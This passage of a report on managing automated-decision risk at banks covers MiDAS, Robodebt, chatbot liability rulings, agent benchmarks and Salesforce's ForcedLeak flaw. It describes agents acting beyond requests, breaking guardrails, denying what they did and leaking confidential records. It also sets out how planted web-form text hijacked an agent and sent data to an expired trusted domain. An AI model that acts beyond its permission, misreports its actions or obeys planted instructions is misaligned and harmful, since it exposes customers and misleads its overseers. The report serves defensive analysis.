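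The courts struggled to decide who was responsible for a decision that no individual had made. A settlement in a separate federal case required the state to suspend collections and review the findings. In Bauserman's case, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. By 2024, those affected had waited nearly nine years for a settlement, according to the University of Michigan's STPP.

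In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit held that the officials Geskey and Moffett-Massey were immune from the remaining claims. It found that no earlier ruling had clearly established that the notices were unconstitutional, and it did not decide whether they were. By then the case concerned four people, none of whom had lost ongoing benefits. In an earlier ruling, an appeals court had answered one attempt to shift responsibility onto the software by writing that "MiDAS did not create itself". The contractors blamed the agency, which had written the rules.

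Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar calculation. From 2015, the government compared the annual income in people's tax office records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. If the two did not match and the person supplied no better evidence, the scheme spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result. A student who worked only in the summer could appear to have earned wages all year. People then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

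### Simple rules that fall outside the definition

A bank that ran a system like MiDAS today could reasonably leave it out of its model inventory, because SR 26-2 generally excludes fixed rules and simple arithmetic, and dividing a quarter's wages by 13 is simple arithmetic. The system would probably not appear in a separate register of AI systems either.

In court, the contractors called automatic decision-making by MiDAS a "myth", arguing that the software used no artificial intelligence. The district court replied that they had missed the point, because the plaintiffs were complaining about rigid rules that produced automatic findings, whether or not the software was sophisticated.

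A system's complexity is a reasonable guide to how hard it is to test, but not to how much harm it can do. MiDAS was easy to test. A validator who asked whether its design suited its purpose would have seen at once that it was meant to find intentional fraud but had no means of assessing intent. Checking ten files that included weekly payslips could have exposed the problem with averaged wages. These simple errors were so damaging because the system had the authority to impose a fourfold penalty and begin seizing tax refunds.

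A risk inventory limited to complex models or to AI would omit such a system, so no one would have to test it. Inventories therefore need to cover any system that can act on people without prior approval, including one made entirely of if-then rules.

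## Air Canada's chatbot and other false statements to customers

An AI system can cause a loss without changing a record or moving money, because customers act on what a company tells them. In the best-known example, a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer a wrong answer about refunds in November 2022. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay the customer C$812.02, and lawyers still compare newer chatbot cases with this one.

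### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue by completing a refund form, as reproduced in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the website, where Air Canada stated that the policy did not apply once travel was complete.

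Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto that day and a return ticket five days later, and applied for the refund on November 17. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. A customer making such a claim has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

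Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That phrase is Rivers's paraphrase, though people often attribute it to the airline. Rivers called the argument "remarkable" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

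The airline's better argument was that Moffatt could have found the correct policy by following the link. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust the page more than the chatbot, and should not have to check one part of a website against another. A company therefore cannot count on a link to the correct policy to protect it from liability when its chatbot misstates that policy.

Rivers awarded $650.88 for the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The difference should have been $670.88 by the ruling's own figures, because two of its sums are each off by $10.

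### How far the ruling reaches

The Air Canada ruling is weak precedent. The Civil Resolution Tribunal has said in another case that its earlier decisions "are not binding". As of *Latera Engineering Inc. v. 0910276 B.C. Ltd* (2020), it could award at most $5,000 in a small claim. National Magazine, a Canadian legal publication, wrote that the rules on AI and corporate liability "probably won't be written in small claims court".

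Air Canada also defended itself poorly, relying on its tariff (the contract terms for its tickets) without giving the tribunal a copy. The ruling therefore leaves open whether well-drafted terms could protect a company. The ruling also depends on a finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a stronger defence.

The case is also weak evidence about language models, because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. A fixed script with a mistake in it could have given the same answer.

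### A stronger ruling from Germany

On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic clinic whose two managing directors are doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. Neither has completed specialist training. In April 2025, the clinic's AI chatbot described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and then as specialists in "aesthetic medicine", a title that does not exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

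The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and published the judgment, which addresses several defences that Air Canada did not raise. The clinic argued that its chatbot worked autonomously, by calculating probabilities, so no person had decided what it would answer. The court replied that the clinic had chosen to use the chatbot and had enough control over it. After the complaint, the clinic had easily stopped the false answers by adding an instruction to reply neutrally to questions about specialists and a filter that removed the German word for "specialist".

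The clinic also said that a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own texts, which were correct. The court still held the clinic liable because it regarded the false answers as the clinic's own commercial conduct. The judges added that the clinic would have been liable even under a test of reasonable care. Prospective patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications, and the repair was so easy that the clinic should have made it before launch.

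Finally, the clinic claimed that people know AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The court found no basis for this and thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. It reasoned that the clinic would hardly have installed the chatbot if customers distrusted such answers.

The court ordered the clinic to stop making the false statements or face a fine of up to €250,000 per violation, and to pay €260 in costs, but no patient had to prove a loss. It left open whether a company is liable when a user provokes a false answer with leading questions. The court also allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not yet final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). In Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), the lawyer Marian Klingebiel suggests in a commentary that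 the ruling's principle may extend to data protection and to false statements about prices or delivery.

In June, another German court held Google responsible for the AI summaries in its search results. It too rejected the defence that users can check for themselves (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*).

A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. A general-purpose chatbot had invented a university campus and then promised to pay the user 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued the chatbot's developer for almost 10,000 yuan. According to Sixth Tone, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that an AI system has no legal status of its own and cannot make a binding promise, and that the developer had not authorised the chatbot to make one on the company's behalf. Neither side appealed, according to Gowling WLG.

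Both Rivers and the Hangzhou court said a chatbot is not a legal person, but only Air Canada had to pay. This is probably because the airline had put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about its own fares, while the Chinese developer offered a tool for questions about almost anything. A bank's customer-service agent is much more like the airline's chatbot.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar US decision as of June. It interprets the Canadian and German cases as signs that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, for what their chatbots tell customers. Strict liability describes the German ruling better than the Canadian one, which required negligence. California's AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026 according to EPIC, bars companies from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm",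 but they can still dispute whether the system caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

In its March 2026 guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) similarly tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. The guidance is not binding, as the law firm RPC points out, but the underlying consumer law is.

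### Companies that paid without a ruling

A false message can do harm even if nobody sues. In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI programming tool from the startup Anysphere, were logged out when they switched between devices. Those who contacted support received an email from "Sam" saying that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that no such policy existed and that Sam was an AI system.

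Users discussed the supposed policy on Reddit and Hacker News, where several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Cursor corrected the statement on Reddit about three hours after the first post, according to dev.ua. Its co-founder Michael Truell apologised and said that the affected user had received a refund. The logouts came from a change meant to improve security. It is unclear how many customers Cursor lost, because the evidence is mainly forum posts.

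eWeek reports that Cursor now labels support replies written by AI. This is more honest than signing them with a human name, but it does not make the answers correct. A label probably would not have changed the outcome for the German clinic, given the court's view that people trust such answers.

In Toronto, a BMW dealership's chatbot called Quinn offered a customer C$27,162.79 for a used X3 and booked an appointment to complete the sale. An employee then withdrew the offer, which was reportedly about $7,000 too high, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026). The offer equaled the amount the customer still owed on the car. The sales manager said an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake this balance for the purchase price, The Drive reports. The dealership reinstated the offer after CBC contacted it and now has people handle such deals, according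 to Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026).

### Why sending a message is an action

An agent that only answers questions can still do harm, even though it cannot change any records, because its messages can create a duty for its company. After the chat and the ticket purchases, Air Canada owed Moffatt money that it would not otherwise have owed, although no payment system had processed anything. An agent with authority to make offers could also commit its company to a contract.

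Customers may also rely on a message immediately. Moffatt bought the first ticket on the day of the chat and flew the next day. An employee who reviewed the chatbot's conversations once a month would probably have found the mistake too late.

A correction does not undo that reliance. Moffatt had already taken both flights by the time the airline admitted the error. The employee said the airline would update the chatbot, but an update helps only later customers. To help earlier ones, a company has to keep a log of who received which message and contact those who received the false one.

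An automated answer can also repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks, so the total loss could be far larger than one customer's claim for a few hundred dollars. Suppose 50 customers a week had received the wrong bereavement policy during the roughly 12 weeks before the airline admitted the error. If a third of those 600 people had relied on it and lost $650 each, they would have lost $130,000 in total.

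### How much checking each kind of message can bear

Most messages don't need a person's approval. A company can reasonably choose which ones to check based on what the customer might do if a message is wrong.

| Kind of message | Example at a bank | Possible result of an error | Check before sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | How to report a lost card | Everyone who asks gets bad advice | Staff approve the wording once |
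| Statement about this customer's account | The balance is £310 | The customer misses a payment | Software compares it with the record |
| Promise | The bank will refund a £250 fee | The bank owes money, or breaks its word | Software enforces a limit, and a person approves anything above it |
| Legally required notice | The deadline for an appeal | The customer loses a right | Lawyers approve a fixed text, and a person checks the decision behind it |

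General information is the most common kind, but the answer is usually the same for everyone, so staff can approve it in advance and the agent can quote it instead of writing its own. This is especially useful for fees and rates, where false statements also worry bank supervisors. A filter that removes a word, like the German clinic's, is cruder because it would also block true answers about the employed doctors the clinic had advertised who really were specialists. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), the CMA wants agents to include all unavoidable charges in marketing prices, so an approved answer needs to be complete as well as accurate.

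Staff cannot approve statements about a customer's account in advance, but the bank already holds the correct figure. Software can compare the message with the record in a fraction of a second and confirm that the record belongs to the recipient. It should also check any claim about what the agent did against the log of its actions, since the agents in Huyut's experiment sometimes denied what they had just done. The software must also check that a number means the same thing in the message as in the record. Quinn's offer matched a real figure, so a program that only looked for the number in the customer's file would have approved it.

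Promises are less frequent and can be delayed longer. A bank can require the payment system to accept a refund before the agent tells the customer. Then the customer gets no message about a refund above the limit until a person has approved it, even if the agent made a mistake or an attacker planted text that misled it.

A promise to a customer can be hard to recognise. The Air Canada chatbot's answer looked like general information, but it led a customer to expect money back. A company should therefore treat any message about refunds, prices or eligibility as a possible promise, even when the customer asked only a general question.

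An agent should not write legally required notices. Ordinary software can insert the name, date and amount into a text that lawyers have approved. Someone still needs to test whether people understand the notice and whether it reaches them. Michigan's questionnaire and notices were standard forms, and they were unclear. If a notice comes back as undeliverable, the system should pause the deadline until someone has found the right address.

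## Tests of agents that handle customer records

Michigan's fraud findings and Air Canada's chatbot show how much harm a wrong decision or message can do, but not how often today's agents make mistakes. Researchers measure that by simulating companies with invented customers, having an agent handle the customers' requests, and checking whether the records are correct afterward.

### An imitation shop and airline

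*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for most of these tests. It comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, and simulates an online shop with 1,000 orders and an airline with 2,000 reservations. The agent receives a written policy and tools. Some tools only look things up, while others cancel an order, change an address or rebook a flight.

A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, Davis wants whichever saves more money, and asks how much each would save. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent should return the bottle, refund the right credit card and state both amounts,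 54.04 for the return and 41.64 for the exchange.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the only correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contain the required figures. An agent that refunds the wrong card fails, even if it sounded helpful. Each customer's instructions are written to allow only one correct outcome, so nobody has to judge the conversations by hand.

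The shop and the airline also have both rules that the software enforces and rules that the agent is only instructed to follow. The shop's software rejects a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The airline's policy sets a free baggage allowance for each type of ticket and membership, but its booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. If the agent misreads the policy, the customer pays the wrong amount.

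In 2024 the best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of its failures on the shop tasks. In just over half, the agent entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong information. In a quarter it chose the wrong kind of action, and in most of the rest it did only part of what the customer asked.

Removing the policy from the agent's instructions lowered GPT-4o's score on the shop tasks only from 61% to 57%, which suggests that the model had mostly been relying on common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, its score fell from about a third to 11%. A bank's rules are often arbitrary too, so an agent that does well on intuitive requests may still not be following the bank's policy.

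### Harder tests and newer scores

In the shop and airline tests, only the agent can act. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a phone company whose customers have to do some of the work themselves, such as changing a setting on their phone. Agents did much worse when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled everything. But in late November 2026, the best score in the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a ranking by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, was 99.1%.

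Sierra's next test, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), is set in a bank. It has 698 documents covering the bank's products, rules and procedures, and 97 tasks. On average, each task requires about 19 of the documents and nine or ten tool calls. The agent has to find the relevant rules, and it learns about some of its tools only by reading the documents. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so an agent that handles the requests in the order they arrive will fail.

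When Sierra released the test in March 2026, the best agent completed 25.5% of the tasks. Even when the researchers gave agents exactly the right documents, the best score was 39.7%, so difficulty finding the rules explained only some of the failures. In about 4% of the failures, agents accepted a customer's claim without checking it. For example, when a customer claimed that the bank had approved all of their disputes and asked for the money, many agents paid even though the bank's system showed a dispute still under review.

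A few months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 37.4%, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update on the test. By December 1, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%. The best score doubled in nine months, although different organisations ran the tests and their set-ups may differ. The leading model still fails about half of the tasks. Leading models regularly score above 80% on the older shop, airline and phone tasks.

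A test that compares final databases counts doing nothing and doing something harmful as the same failure. AutomationBench, a test by the software company Zapier, distinguishes between the two. It has 657 office tasks across simulated versions of 40 applications, including Gmail and Salesforce. Each task has objectives, which the agent must achieve, and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and must still hold at the end.

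Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reports that in July every model broke some of these guardrails. Even the model with the fewest violations broke about one for every two tasks. The top-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, completed 73% of the objectives, but its score fell to 48.6% when violations counted against it. Finance tasks were the hardest. Across all models, agents completed about a third of the finance objectives and around 60% of those in customer support.

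By late November, Google's Gemini 4 Neon had raised the best score to 79.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* ranking. If violations are ignored, it completed 94% of the objectives. That gap of 15 points is down from 24 for July's leader, so the best agents have become more careful as well as more capable. But a low number of violations is not enough on its own. Some older and much smaller models average 0.00 violations per task, probably because they do too little to break anything.

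Progress has been much slower on a test by ServiceNow, which makes software for running company operations. Its 1,117 tasks include customer service and staff records, and an agent must pass every check on the final databases to complete a task. If a folder should contain four files, an agent that adds a fifth gets no credit. In July, Claude Fable 5 passed 79% of the individual checks but completed only 51% of the tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026). On December 2, it still ranked first in Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, which by then included OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The scores alone don't show whether the remaining tasks are very hard or some of the checks are wrong.

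Agents also still do more than customers ask. Sierra found that many models completed the expected actions correctly, then took others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer had only ordered a replacement card. Unless someone reviews the dispute first, the bank starts investigating a fraud that nobody reported.

### Would the agent keep a secret?

An agent can also do harm by revealing a record without changing it. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) tested this at Salesforce, whose software many companies use to store customer records. They filled two copies of that software with more than 80,000 invented records and wrote 4,280 requests. The agents could search the records and answer questions but not change anything.

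The best agent completed about 58% of the ordinary tasks when the request contained all the necessary information. When agents had to ask the customer for missing details, the best score was about 35%. In nine of the 20 failed conversations the researchers examined from the strongest model, it had not obtained everything it needed.

Of the 4,280 requests, 480 were attempts to obtain confidential information. Some were requests for another customer's email address, phone number or orders. Others were for internal figures, such as an analysis of how long sales take, or for company knowledge, such as an unpublished pricing strategy. The agent was supposed to refuse, and another language model judged whether it did.

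Under ordinary instructions, the agents almost never refused. The highest refusal rate among the nine models was 2.9%. The researchers then added an explicit instruction to decline requests for sensitive information, which helped some models much more than others:

| Model, single-message requests | Refusals before | Refusals after | Tasks completed before | Tasks completed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
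| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 34.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 62.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that instructing agents to protect confidential information makes them less useful. Their results support this for some models, but GPT-4o mini refused most often and completed as many tasks as it did without the instruction. The instruction was less effective in longer conversations, where GPT-4o mini's refusal rate was 47.9%.

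All of these models are now old, and current ones may refuse far more often. But the tests also did not apply least privilege, since every agent could search every record and only its instructions kept the information confidential. Narrower permissions would protect other customers' records whether or not the agent refused. They would do less to protect internal rules, because the agent may need to read the refund criteria to apply them.

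### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent's average score doesn't show whether it would give two customers with the same request the same result. Programmers often let a model try a task several times and keep a version that works, so they measure the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A bank can't retry refunds this way, because each attempt could pay out money. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks.

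To estimate it, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four runs of a task, and k is 2. There are six possible pairs of runs, and three of them contain only successes, so the estimate for that task is 3/6, or 50%. Squaring the success rate of 75% would give 56%. That shortcut is too high on average, because the observed rate is itself partly a matter of luck.

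In τ-bench, every run of a task uses the same request and database, but the simulated customer words the request differently. A pass^8 score is therefore roughly the chance that eight customers with the same request all get the right outcome.

Two agents that each succeed in 90% of runs can have different pass^8 scores. If the first has a 10% chance of failing each attempt at any task, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. If the second always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^8 is 90%.

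The second agent's failures are much easier to find. Running every task once exposes all of them, and each one happens again when the tester repeats the task. The tester can then look for what the failed tasks have in common, and if they all involve joint accounts, the bank can send those requests to its staff. With the first agent, a tester who runs a task once has only a 10% chance of seeing it fail, and would need 22 runs for a 90% chance. Even then, the bank can't remove the failures by taking one type of request away from the agent. It has to check every action or improve the agent.

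Repeating tests does not reveal failures in cases the tests leave out. If an agent always mishandles joint accounts but none of the tasks involves one, running the tasks a hundred times will not reveal the problem, and every customer with a joint account will get the wrong result. The agent can still have a high pass^8 (the chance that it completes a task correctly in all eight attempts), which would be falsely reassuring.

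Real agents fall between these two extremes. When Sierra released its banking test, GPT-5.2 averaged 25.5% and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. If every task had been equally hard and the failures random, its pass^4 would have been 0.4% (0.255^4). Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, while it completed others nearly every time.

GPT-5.5 raised pass^4, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts, to 20.6%. Its average success rate per attempt was 37.4%, so after one success at a task, it had a 55% chance (20.6/37.4) of succeeding in all of the next three attempts. One successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that an agent can be left to do a task alone.

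Agents with similar average accuracy can also differ in how consistent their results are. In *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a ranking from Princeton University, one agent has an accuracy of 83.1% and scores 0.77 for reaching the same outcome in repeated runs. Another has an accuracy of 80.8% but scores 0.65 for consistency. A bank that compared only their accuracy would see little difference between them.

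### From an error rate to a number of customers

A small error rate can affect many people if nobody notices the errors. A bank can estimate how many with a simple formula:

customers affected = cases per day × error rate × days to detection

If a bank's agent handles 5,000 cases a day and gets 3% of them wrong, and the bank takes 14 days to notice, the errors affect 5,000 × 0.03 × 14 = 2,100 customers. This assumes that each case involves a different customer and that the bank stops the agent as soon as it notices the errors. If switching the agent off takes three more days, the errors affect another 450 customers.

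The bank shouldn't take its error rate from a published test, because researchers choose difficult tasks, whereas many real customers only want to know their balance or replace a card. An agent that fails half of Sierra's banking tasks might get only 3% of the bank's ordinary cases wrong. The bank needs to measure the agent's error rate on a random sample of its own cases.

Each control changes at least one term of the formula. The figures in the table are illustrative, and each row starts again from 2,100 customers.

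| Control | What changes | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent a tenth of the cases at first | 500 cases a day | 210 |
| Send staff the tenth of cases that causes two thirds of the errors | 4,500 cases a day, 1.1% wrong | 700 |
| Have software block actions that contradict the records | 2% wrong | 1,400 |
| Have a person approve each action, and catch half of the errors | 1.5% wrong | 1,050 |
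| Compare the log of actions with the bank's policy every day | 1 day to detection | 150 |

Because the terms multiply, two modest controls can protect more customers than one laborious control. If the bank starts with 500 cases a day and checks the log daily, the errors affect 15 customers. Approving every action takes far more work, and if reviewers catch only half of the errors, 1,050 customers are still affected.

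Checking a small random sample of cases can speed up detection. If staff check one case in 50 soon after the agent has acted, an average of about 50 cases will go wrong up to and including the first error they see, whatever the error rate. For an agent that handles 5,000 cases a day, a 3% error rate means 150 errors a day, and staff should see one in about eight hours on average. At 0.1%, the agent makes five errors a day, and they should see one in about ten days. The calculation assumes that staff recognise an error when they see one, which is unlikely if they work from the same rules as the system, as Michigan's examiners did.

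The formula counts customers but doesn't measure how much harm each one suffers. It gives the same result for 2,100 misspelled names, which a bank can correct in an afternoon, as for 2,100 account statements sent to strangers.

### How far to trust the tests

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a language model playing a customer can miscalculate, forget things or accept a product without checking that it is the right one, but they argue that real customers do this too and that agents have to cope with it. Barres and Dong made their simulated customers more dependable by limiting them to what a real customer could see and do on the phone.

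Mistakes by the simulated customer seem to be fairly rare. Shi and colleagues had two people with customer-service expertise label 194 conversations, and only four contained an error that could have made the task impossible. Huang and colleagues found one error in 20 conversations, though such a small sample is consistent with a true rate of almost 25%. These checks show that the simulated customers mostly follow their instructions, but not whether they behave like real customers. Shi and colleagues concede that theirs lack slang, poor grammar and differences in expertise.

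Newer tests include more of this messiness. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds emotional customers in ten kinds of business. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement describes a telephone test with accents, background noise, interruptions and bad lines. If an agent mishears a name or an email address, it cannot confirm who is calling, and the rest of the task fails. The best voice agent's score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, according to Sierra's *tau voice benchmarking real time voice agents on real world tasks*, but the best text agents reached about 85%. A bank therefore shouldn't assume an agent it has tested in writing will work as well on the phone.

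Faulty answer keys are a more serious problem. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks, 24 of the 50 have known faults, such as wrong answers or contradictory policies, so an agent could do the right thing and still fail. Princeton uses only the other 26 for its main results. Sierra has since corrected many tasks with help from an audit by Amazon and fixes from Anthropic, and *MAD-OPD* (2026) counts more than 75 fixes in the shop and airline sets.

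These corrections make new scores more trustworthy but make comparisons with 2024 scores less so. Some of the rise from GPT-4o's 35% on the airline tasks probably comes from better answer keys. With only 26 tasks left, a difference of two or three points is weak evidence that one agent is better than another. Repeated runs help find the remaining faults. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task at least 40 times and inspected the ones that always failed, because the task itself could be faulty.

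Public test tasks can also end up in the agents being tested. In December 2025, Princeton withdrew one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* ranking because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test. Zapier keeps the tasks behind the AutomationBench-AA scores private, which prevents such leaks but makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the tasks.

A test that compares the final database with an answer key can miss misconduct that leaves no trace there, even if the key is correct. Yao and colleagues note that an agent might return an order without first asking the customer to confirm, and still get full marks. An agent might also open an unrelated customer's file while completing the task correctly. CRMArena-Pro tests what agents reveal, but its agents cannot change records. For an agent that can both reveal information and change records, this is another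 reason to test from the log, which should also include what the agent read.

Rare errors are the hardest to measure. Suppose an agent passed all 97 of Sierra's banking tasks, and the tasks were a random sample of a bank's cases. At the usual 95% confidence level, the agent's true error rate could still be as high as 3%, the rate that affected 2,100 customers in the example. Ruling out an error rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a failure. Barres and Dong's program for generating tasks makes it easier to produce large numbers of them, but it can only combine situations that somebody thought to include.

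An average test score is a poor guide to the danger from attackers, because they don't choose their cases at random. An attacker who uses prompt injection can keep trying until one version works. The customer who lied about a dispute in Sierra's test was a mild opponent by comparison, since the agent only had to check the bank's records.

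## Salesforce Agentforce: customer data exposed through text an agent reads

Companies use Salesforce's Agentforce platform to build agents for sales, marketing and customer service. In September 2025, Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in the platform. A stranger with no password could fill in a form on a company's public website and get the company's agent to send out other people's details.

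### From a web form to a leak

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns each enquiry from a website form into a record of a potential customer, or lead. According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw affected every organisation that used Agentforce with this feature switched on. The form's large text field had room for instructions to an agent as well as an enquiry.

The text the stranger submitted through the form had no effect until an employee asked the agent an ordinary question about that lead. The agent then fetched the record from the database, so the model received the stranger's text along with the employee's question. The agent followed both sets of instructions, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users.

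This kind of prompt injection is indirect because the attacker leaves text where an agent will read it, rather than messaging the agent directly. It works because a language model receives commands and information as one stretch of text, with nothing that reliably separates them. Databases had a similar weakness until programmers learned to send commands and data separately. Language models have no such separation, so training can make them less likely to follow planted instructions but can't guarantee that they will ignore them.

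The permissions each company had given the agent determined what it could read. SC Media's *New Salesforce AI agent vulnerability enables data compromise* lists email addresses, information about sales in progress and historical records among the data at risk.

An attacker also needed a way to get the data out of Salesforce. The agent's reply could make the employee's browser contact an outside web address and send it the data. Salesforce limited which addresses the browser could contact, but the registration for one of the trusted addresses had expired. Noma's researchers bought it for $5, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation*.

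There is no sign that anyone stole real customer data this way. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes what attackers could have done, although its headline suggests an actual theft. Apostol (2025), in *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*, also describes a potential breach. The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because a leak could have looked like ordinary web traffic.

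Noma rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 on the standard severity scale for security flaws, which does not measure how likely anyone is to exploit them. Noma sells security software for agents, so it benefits from alarming findings, but Salesforce treated the flaw as real and fixed it.

### What Salesforce changed

Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, Salesforce has blocked Agentforce agents since September 8 from using outside web addresses that a company's administrators have not approved. Salesforce also secured the expired address again, Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports. These measures closed the route by which data could leave, but they did not stop an agent from following instructions in a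 stranger's text.

Salesforce's *Security Advisories* from August 2025 also announced that agents would need a person's confirmation for more actions: updating a customer's contact details, cancelling an order and resetting a password. The company gave prompt injection as the reason, without mentioning ForcedLeak. Confirmation makes it harder for planted text to change records, but it probably would not have prevented this leak, because the data left through a reply to a question and nobody would have thought to confirm a reply. It also fails if the agent asks the attacker to confirm.

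Fixing one leak did not remove the underlying weakness. In April 2026, another firm, Capsule Security, reported that attackers could extract company data through public forms from both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a similar platform. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that Salesforce and Microsoft had issued patches.

### Three conditions for a theft

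The programmer Simon Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, calls the flaw a classic case of the "lethal trifecta", his name for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, because the attacker needs data worth stealing, a way to instruct the agent, and a way to receive the data.

Suppose a bank has an agent that helps staff answer enquiries from its website. The table rates only the risk that a stranger uses the agent to steal customer data.

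| What the bank allows | Missing condition | Risk of theft | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads enquiries and all customer records, and its replies can contact any web address | None | High | A stranger can take any customer's data |
| The agent reads each enquiry separately and has no access to customer records | Private data | Low | Planted text can mislead staff |
| The agent reads customer records but only text that staff have written | Outside text | Low | A dishonest employee can misuse it |
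| The agent reads enquiries and records, but software blocks everything it tries to send outside the bank | A way out | Low, if the block works | Planted text can mislead staff or change records |

A single change therefore moves the agent from high to low risk, even though every row uses the same language model. BeyondMachines advises companies not to enable agents at all. That would also prevent the theft, but the bank can get most of the same protection by removing one condition.

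The bank has to make sure the condition is really missing. Salesforce had a rule on outside addresses, but the list behind it was out of date, so an assessor who read the rule before ForcedLeak could have wrongly concluded that agents had no way to send data to a stranger. A bank that relies on such a block should test it by trying to send harmless data out, and check regularly that the bank still controls the addresses on its list.

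Hiding data from the model can remove one of the conditions that make a leak possible, while telling an agent to keep data confidential doesn't, as the low refusal rates in Salesforce's own CRMArena-Pro test suggest. The security company PromptArmor points to a Salesforce setting that replaces sensitive details with placeholders before the text reaches the model. The model then has less to reveal, but the agent can't check a customer's phone number if it sees only a placeholder.

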